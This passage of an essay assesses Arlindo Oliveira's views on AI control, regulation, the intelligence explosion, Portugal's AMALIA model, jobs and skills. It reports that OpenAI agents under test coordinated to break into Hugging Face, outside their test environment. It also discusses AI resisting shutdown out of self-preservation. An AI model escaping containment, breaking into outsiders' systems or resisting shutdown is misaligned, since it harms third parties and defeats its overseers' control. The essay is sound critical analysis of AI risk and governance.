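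That phrase fits the technology well. Statistical language models had been predicting the next word for decades. The new models differed in their scale and in their later training on human preferences. But they did not fit the account of AI in Oliveira's 2019 essay, because one model could translate, summarise a contract, write a program and discuss a poem, without a separate system for each task.

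In the June 2018 talk, Oliveira himself had said that in five years AI would probably have done less than people expected. He was applying Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His forecast was about right for self-driving cars but too cautious about conversation, since ChatGPT arrived four and a half years later and surprised most experts.

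In a March 2024 interview with *Mais Educativa*, Oliveira said that people draw on plans, goals and motivations when they use language. He said these were still "completely absent" from language models, which also had no consciousness, emotions or free will. Fluent text is therefore good evidence of an intention in a person, but much weaker evidence in a program that learned to imitate text. Oliveira nevertheless welcomed machines with "sensitivity and empathy", because they would be able to identify people's needs. This is consistent with his view that the models have no emotions if he meant that a machine could recognise sadness without feeling it.

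Oliveira's view of what the models feel was better supported than his view of their goals. By the time of the interview, programmers had built simple AI agents from language models. AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, took a goal from its user, had the model break it into steps, carried out a step and gave the result back to the model to decide what to do next. It often got stuck or repeated the same steps, but it did pursue the goal its user had given it. A program can take actions that nobody wanted without having desires of its own, so the absence of human motivations is a weak reason for confidence about control.

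### "Total" control

The same interviewer asked Oliveira how much control people had over AI. "At this moment, control is total," he answered. It was hard to predict whether people would ever lose it, he said, but if they did, legislation would take care of the problem by imposing specific rules. Earlier in the interview, he had said he didn't think the technology was developing too fast for people to control, but acknowledged that opinions differed.

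If control means being able to turn a system off, he was mostly right about the chatbots of March 2024, because they ran in data centres and their owners could shut them down. The main exception was models whose files anyone could download. After the files of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta could not recall the copies.

Control can also mean getting a system to behave as its makers intend, and in that sense it was far from total. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, so it had control of the first kind, but it had not prevented the behaviour. Oliveira's 2019 argument gives a good reason why, since a company can't count on a system to follow a moral rule if it can't simply write that rule into the system.

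His reliance on legislation is harder to defend. Laws act on people and companies, so a court order to stop a system will have no effect if the company has lost the ability to stop it. Legislation is more useful beforehand, when it can require tests or forbid a dangerous design.

Oliveira may have had a milder failure in mind, in which a system causes harm, its owner can still withdraw it, and lawmakers then tighten the rules. Aviation became safer in much the same way. This approach works when accidents are survivable and the technology changes slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved the act in the same month as Oliveira's interview, and its first bans took effect in February 2025, almost four years after the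 proposal.

In 2019 Oliveira told Azevedo that a law against discrimination by AI systems was possible but would be hard to put into practice. Portugal already banned racial discrimination in hiring, he said, but nobody knew whether companies obeyed, because they were opaque about how they chose people. A company that had never hired a woman would be easy to catch, but subtler cases would be harder. If enforcement is that uncertain against employers who can read the law and fear a fine, it is a poor safeguard against a system that its own developers can't control.

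### Moniz Pereira's criticism

Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, criticised Oliveira in 2023 for playing down the harms of AI. He also objected that Oliveira's articles did not identify him as a director of Caixa Geral de Depósitos. Moniz Pereira spoke in the Culturgest series that Oliveira helped to curate. A box published with the 2019 *Expresso* interview described a paper in which Moniz Pereira and two colleagues warned that a race for supremacy in AI could have very serious consequences if competitors neglected ethics and safety.

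Oliveira's remarks on privacy give the first complaint some support. He told Azevedo that privacy would become scarcer but that people didn't seem to value it very much, since they kept posting personal information. He expected societies to become more transparent and thought this "essentially positive", though he accepted that others would disagree and that the law would probably have to prevent dangerous abuses. But people may share data because they have little practical choice. Oliveira had suggested this in a 2018 talk, when he called it a mirage to think that anyone could use technology without giving data to the big companies. In that talk he described privacy and the concentration of economic power as important issues, but said the discussion should focus elsewhere.

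He did discuss harms, however. His hiring example clearly shows how AI can discriminate, and in March 2024 he listed disinformation, deepfakes, privacy violations and disruption of the economy and employment as significant risks. It is fairer to criticize his emphasis than to say he denied the dangers.

The complaint about disclosure would hold even if everything in the articles were correct. Banks use AI to make decisions about people. At the April alumni debate, an executive director of Caixa Geral de Depósitos said that AI could show bank staff why it had selected a customer for a product, which would make the product easier to sell. A reader of an article on privacy or AI regulation could reasonably want to know that its author sat on that bank's board.

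Oliveira does not appear to have replied publicly. The Caixa Geral de Depósitos (2024) programme for an event in Braga introduced him as both a Técnico professor and a director of the bank, and the speakers' agency Thinking Heads lists the directorship in its biography of him. These more recent descriptions don't help readers of a newspaper article that omits the post.

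## 2025 and 2026: the intelligence explosion, control, regulation and work

In an opinion article for the newspaper *Público*, Oliveira asked whether AI systems would one day create new knowledge. According to INESC-ID's undated summary, *The Scientists of the future?*, he found experts deeply divided. Some were sure that language models would never do more than predict probabilities. Others expected the technology to go beyond statistics and change how people do science, with human and digital scientists working closely together.

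INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira addresses machine learning, AI and societal change on “Despolariza”* (2026) reports that Oliveira repeated on the podcast his view of the brain as a statistical machine. If he is right, a model may not need to go beyond statistics to discover something, because people never did either. This answers the objection that models only do statistics, but it doesn't show that any particular model can make discoveries, since even a spam filter is a statistical machine.

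It helps a great deal if a model can check its guesses. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a valid proof each time it tries, and a separate program can recognise a valid proof. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, which settles Oliveira's question for mathematics. Such a proof may be new to everyone even though the model produced each word of it by prediction. Progress is harder where checking is slow, as in medicine, where a trial can take years.

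### The generative AI book

In January 2025, INESC-ID announced *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, a book Oliveira wrote for the same foundation as his 2019 essay. When the English translation came out, Oliveira (2026) summed up its argument in the blog post *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He sees the surge of interest in generative AI as the culmination of a long scientific trajectory, not the result of a sudden or mysterious breakthrough. The book covers neural networks, language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and diffusion, which turns random noise into an image step by step. He wanted to give readers the concepts to think critically about these systems, and he stressed how hard it is to anticipate their long-term impact.

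The history supports him, since researchers were training neural networks decades before ChatGPT. But gradual technical progress can still have sudden effects. If an AI agent gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can make the agent useful to a company.

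The book also asks whether machines might one day have rights and responsibilities like ours, a question Oliveira had raised in *The Digital Mind*. His 2025 blog post *The Coming Consensus on AI Consciousness* responded to an article in *Science* by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino. In it, he predicted that society would come to accept that AI can be conscious, at least in principle. Some theories of consciousness consist of lists of features, such as attention and a model of the world, that engineers can increasingly build into machines. He added that many people already believe language models could be conscious because the models behave like people. This behavior makes the belief likely to spread, but it is weak evidence that the belief is true.

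Oliveira worried that people who believed an AI was conscious might attribute to it a goal of self-preservation. An AI with that goal might resist being shut down or come to see humans as threats. He mentioned Bengio and Elmoznino's alternative of keeping AI closer to a tool. But the danger doesn't depend on beliefs about consciousness, because, as Russell had argued, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

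### "Rapidly approaching the intelligence explosion"

In June 2026 Oliveira told the radio station Renascença and the newspaper *Público* that "we are rapidly approaching the intelligence explosion". In 2019 he had thought it perfectly possible that AGI would never exist. INESC (2026) links the 2026 statement to his view that AI models were approaching the threshold of recursive self-improvement. INESC's account gives no date for the explosion.

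For that to happen, AI has to take over the steps of AI research, including proposing changes to how a model learns, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.

The word "threshold" has a fairly exact meaning here. Suppose one advance makes a company's AI 10% better at research, and that the extra help leads to another advance $k$ times as large, and so on. The total gain is

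$$10\% \times (1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots).$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the gains shrink and add up to only 20%. If $k$ is above the threshold of 1, say 1.1, each gain is bigger than the last, and growth continues until something runs out, such as chips, electricity or good ideas. AI can be very useful to researchers while $k$ is still well below 1.

The size of $k$ depends partly on how much of the research AI can do, because the tasks left to people hold up the rest. If AI does a share $f$ of the work instantly and people do the remainder at their old speed, research becomes

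$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. At 50%, that is twice as fast. At 90%, it is ten times as fast, so automating the last few kinds of task matters far more than automating the first few. Even these figures are generous to AI, because they ignore the time people spend checking the results and waiting for experiments to finish.

AI agents could therefore do half of the research and start the feedback loop even if an intelligence explosion is not close. Oliveira's forecast is more plausible if the agents are also about to take over the remaining tasks.

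### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon warned AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hajdari (2026) wrote in *A gamble with our lives* that he also said executives privately feared a catastrophe while racing to build the technology.

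Three days later RTP published an interview in which Oliveira responded. He placed Coxon's opinion within a "vast spectrum", from the most conservative views to the view that catastrophe has a reasonable probability. He said there was no "zero risk" in the safety and control of AI, but expected people to be protected.

Oliveira was right about the spectrum of opinion. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the same process that Oliveira had said was near. At the other end of the spectrum, the Portuguese economist Pedro Santa Clara spoke of "enormous hysteria" and thought companies had an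 interest in slowing the technology down, as RTP's *Pedro Santa Clara sobre riscos da IA* (2026) reports. A company might well gain from rules that hold back its rivals, but the danger could be real either way, and that motive does little to explain why a researcher would give up his job.

Oliveira had seen a similar division in Paris in early 2025, at two meetings held around an international AI summit. At one, the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan criticised the hype about AGI. At the other, which Russell chaired, speakers treated AGI as a short-term possibility and a danger to humanity, and Bengio argued for a future without AI agents. Oliveira wrote on his blog that both camps were well informed and had essentially the same information, and that the crystal ball seemed "very cloudy" to him. In *Boomers vs. Doomers*, the abstract of a talk he gave that May, Oliveira (2025) asked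 whether people could replace this "radicalized discussion" with a more constructive one.

This kind of uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone. If two experts are equally credible, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%, the estimate should be their average, about 5%. That is half the pessimist's figure but 50 times the optimist's. Oliveira described the range without giving his own position in it, so it's hard to tell how much protection he thought people needed.

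### Agents in a test environment

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and possibly other websites, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026). Oliveira told RTP that agents have enough autonomy to interact with the real world, for example when someone asks an agent to organise a trip. In the recent cases, he said, some agents "decided" to talk to one another and then break into other machines. But he didn't think this had happened completely outside human control, because people had put the agents in an environment to test their capabilities.

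He was right that the agents hadn't started on their own. People had built them, given them a task and begun the test, which makes the incidents less mysterious and less like a rebellion.

But a closed test environment is meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside it. Oliveira's inference would be sound if the agents had broken only into machines set up for the test. They broke into Hugging Face, a real company, so the barrier had failed. Similarly, a virus that leaks from a laboratory isn't under control just because scientists were studying it there.

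Repeated attempts make containment harder for the same reason they make discovery easier. An agent that tries thousands of ways around a barrier needs only one to work, and a company that runs many agents gives them many chances. The developers may still have been able to shut everything down once they noticed. This is a real form of control, but it comes after the damage and depends on noticing in time. Oliveira's "not completely" was more cautious than the "total" control he had described in 2024, but it was still too reassuring for a case in which the agents reached an outsider's computers.

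### Regulation without blocking development

Oliveira has consistently favoured regulation, within limits. In his March 2024 interview with *Mais Educativa*, he wanted regulation to protect human rights while leaving room for the technology to develop, and admitted that this balance was hard to achieve. He thought several uses of the technology could benefit the world, including ranking applicants for jobs and university places, self-driving cars, weapons and marketing.

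The EU's AI Act classes systems that select job applicants or students as high-risk, so companies can sell them if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. This is close to the balance Oliveira asked for, and his 2019 example of a biased hiring system shows why the requirements are useful. The act doesn't cover military AI, although a faulty weapon can do far more harm than a system that ranks students badly.

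In September 2026 Oliveira called for regulation of the use of AI systems. Regulating use would do little to prevent escapes like that summer's, which happened during testing. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. To prevent another escape, lawmakers would need rules on how companies contain agents during tests and how quickly they report failures. Portugal may address part of this, as the minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias, promised legislative work on AI agents in October 2026, according to Observador's *OE2027. Modelo de IA português Amália é instrumento de soberania digital* (2026).

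Oliveira has been less willing to slow the technology down. In the January essay *Will AI systems mostly amplify or erode human capacities?*, Oliveira (2026) wrote that slowing innovation would not make people flourish, and that the answer was to align innovation with human values and capacities. By September more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to pace development, and American politicians including Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

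His January position is hard to reconcile with what he said in June. Regulation takes time, as it did with the AI Act, and an intelligence explosion would leave very little time to regulate. Someone who thinks the explosion is near and also relies on regulation therefore has a strong reason to want more time. Oliveira could reply that Europe would gain nothing by slowing down alone, because the most advanced companies are elsewhere. This is a fair argument against a European pause, but it doesn't apply to an international pause.

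His comments on Europe suggest that he worries more about it falling behind. According to INESC, he described Europe as too fragmented, short of capital and slow to adopt technology on a podcast by the business newspaper *ECO*, recorded after a trip to China, South Korea and Japan. These problems reinforce each other. A start-up that has to adapt its product to many national markets grows more slowly, so investors offer it less money, and it has less to spend on the next market. Regulation could make this worse by adding costs, but a single European law can also help, since the alternative might be 27 national ones.

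### Portuguese government and AMALIA

In the June interview Oliveira also criticised the lack of an integrated vision for using AI in Portugal's public administration. INESC introduced him as a member of the steering committee of the National Artificial Intelligence Agenda, so he had a role in the field he was criticising. He then discussed the state of AMALIA, the Portuguese language model.

The prime minister, Luís Montenegro, announced AMALIA in November 2024, and the government presented it on 1 July 2026, about two weeks after INESC publicised the interview. Executive Digest's *Amália chega esta quarta-feira* (2026) noted that people had been waiting for it for months. When journalists at the magazine *Sábado* tried the model, it invented facts and names and got Portuguese history wrong. They called the result funny but an embarrassment in *Os delírios de AMALIA, a IA portuguesa* (2026).

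The government continued with AMALIA and in September added €1.8 million for a second phase, which includes image and voice capabilities and tools for public administration, according to Tek Notícias' *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais* (2026) reported that the minister António Leitão Amaro said the prototype would move to public service counters. In early November, Matias said that education, justice and defence were already using AMALIA, according to Andrade's *Gonçalo Matias* (2026).

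Matias defends the model as an instrument of "digital sovereignty". A state that runs its own model doesn't have to send sensitive documents to a foreign company, and no supplier can cut it off. That may justify using a weaker model for defence, but it is less convincing at a public counter, where someone asking about a pension mainly needs a correct answer. Developers can reduce invented answers by having the model look up the official text before it replies, but that requires ministries to keep their texts accurate and searchable.

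Oliveira's criticism therefore still applies. Several ministries can adopt the same model without agreeing on which decisions it may influence, who checks its answers or who is responsible for a mistake. The €1.8 million budget is also small, about a fifteenth of the €27.2 million European grant for SAIL, a sustainable AI laboratory at INESC-ID.

### Jobs

In March 2024 Oliveira expected automation to take over repetitive tasks, especially routine writing. His examples were replies to customers, summaries, event reports, meeting minutes and due diligence. He thought creative jobs would remain, as would jobs that involve varied settings or coming up with products and business ideas. He also expected language models to develop from chatbots into interfaces to companies' internal systems, able to carry out accounting and economic analysis.

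Oliveira forecast which tasks AI would take over, but a task is only part of a job. If AI does 40% of the work in a call centre, the company needs only 60% as many people to handle the same number of calls. But if cheaper service leads customers to make two thirds more calls, the company needs as many people as before. So even if his list of tasks is right, we can infer little from it about how many people will lose their jobs.

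His confidence about creative work looks less secure. *Arlindo Oliveira reflects on machine creativity*, published by DEI, his department at Técnico, describes an article in which he welcomed how generative AI opens up art to more people but saw problems for authenticity, copyright and the future of human creativity. Even if designers keep their jobs, clients may pay less for their work.

Oliveira thought the greatest danger was that employers would demand specific skills faster than anyone could train people in them. Automating routine work could add to the shortage, because people often learn a profession by doing that work early on. A lawyer who never did due diligence as a junior may later find it harder to judge whether someone else has done it well.

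### Skills and education

By May 2026 Oliveira was worried about experienced workers too. He said on the *ECO* podcast that AI was greatly increasing productivity, but that he wasn't sure whether people were losing cognitive capacity in the process. According to INESC-ID's *The future of AI and the SAIL project* (2026), he raised the possibility of cognitive atrophy even among programmers but remained optimistic overall.

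One experiment gives his worry some support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The experiment measured what people failed to learn in a short session, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have, which would take years of observation.

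The loss of a skill matters most when people have to catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 5% of its programs and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. One program in a hundred will then be released with a fault. If the reviewer's skill fades and the catch rate falls to 50%, one in forty will be faulty. A better AI system that errs only 2% of the time would bring the rate back to one in a hundred. A decline in human skill can therefore go unnoticed while the machines keep improving, until a system fails in a new way and nobody can find the fault.

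In his January essay, Oliveira proposed that schools make thinking a central goal. He argued that because answers are now abundant but judgment is scarce, schools should spend less time memorising facts and more time on reasoning, interpreting and questioning premises. He said students should learn to challenge what an AI system tells them and to know when to override it or do without it. He also called for support for good journalism and fact-checking, because algorithms that choose what each person reads can leave a society without shared facts to argue about.

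Facts and judgment are harder to separate than he suggests, though most teachers would agree with much of what he says. The people who noticed AMALIA's mistakes about Portuguese history could do so because they knew some of that history. A school that wants students to question machines will still have to make them memorize a good deal and set some work without AI, even when a machine could do it better.
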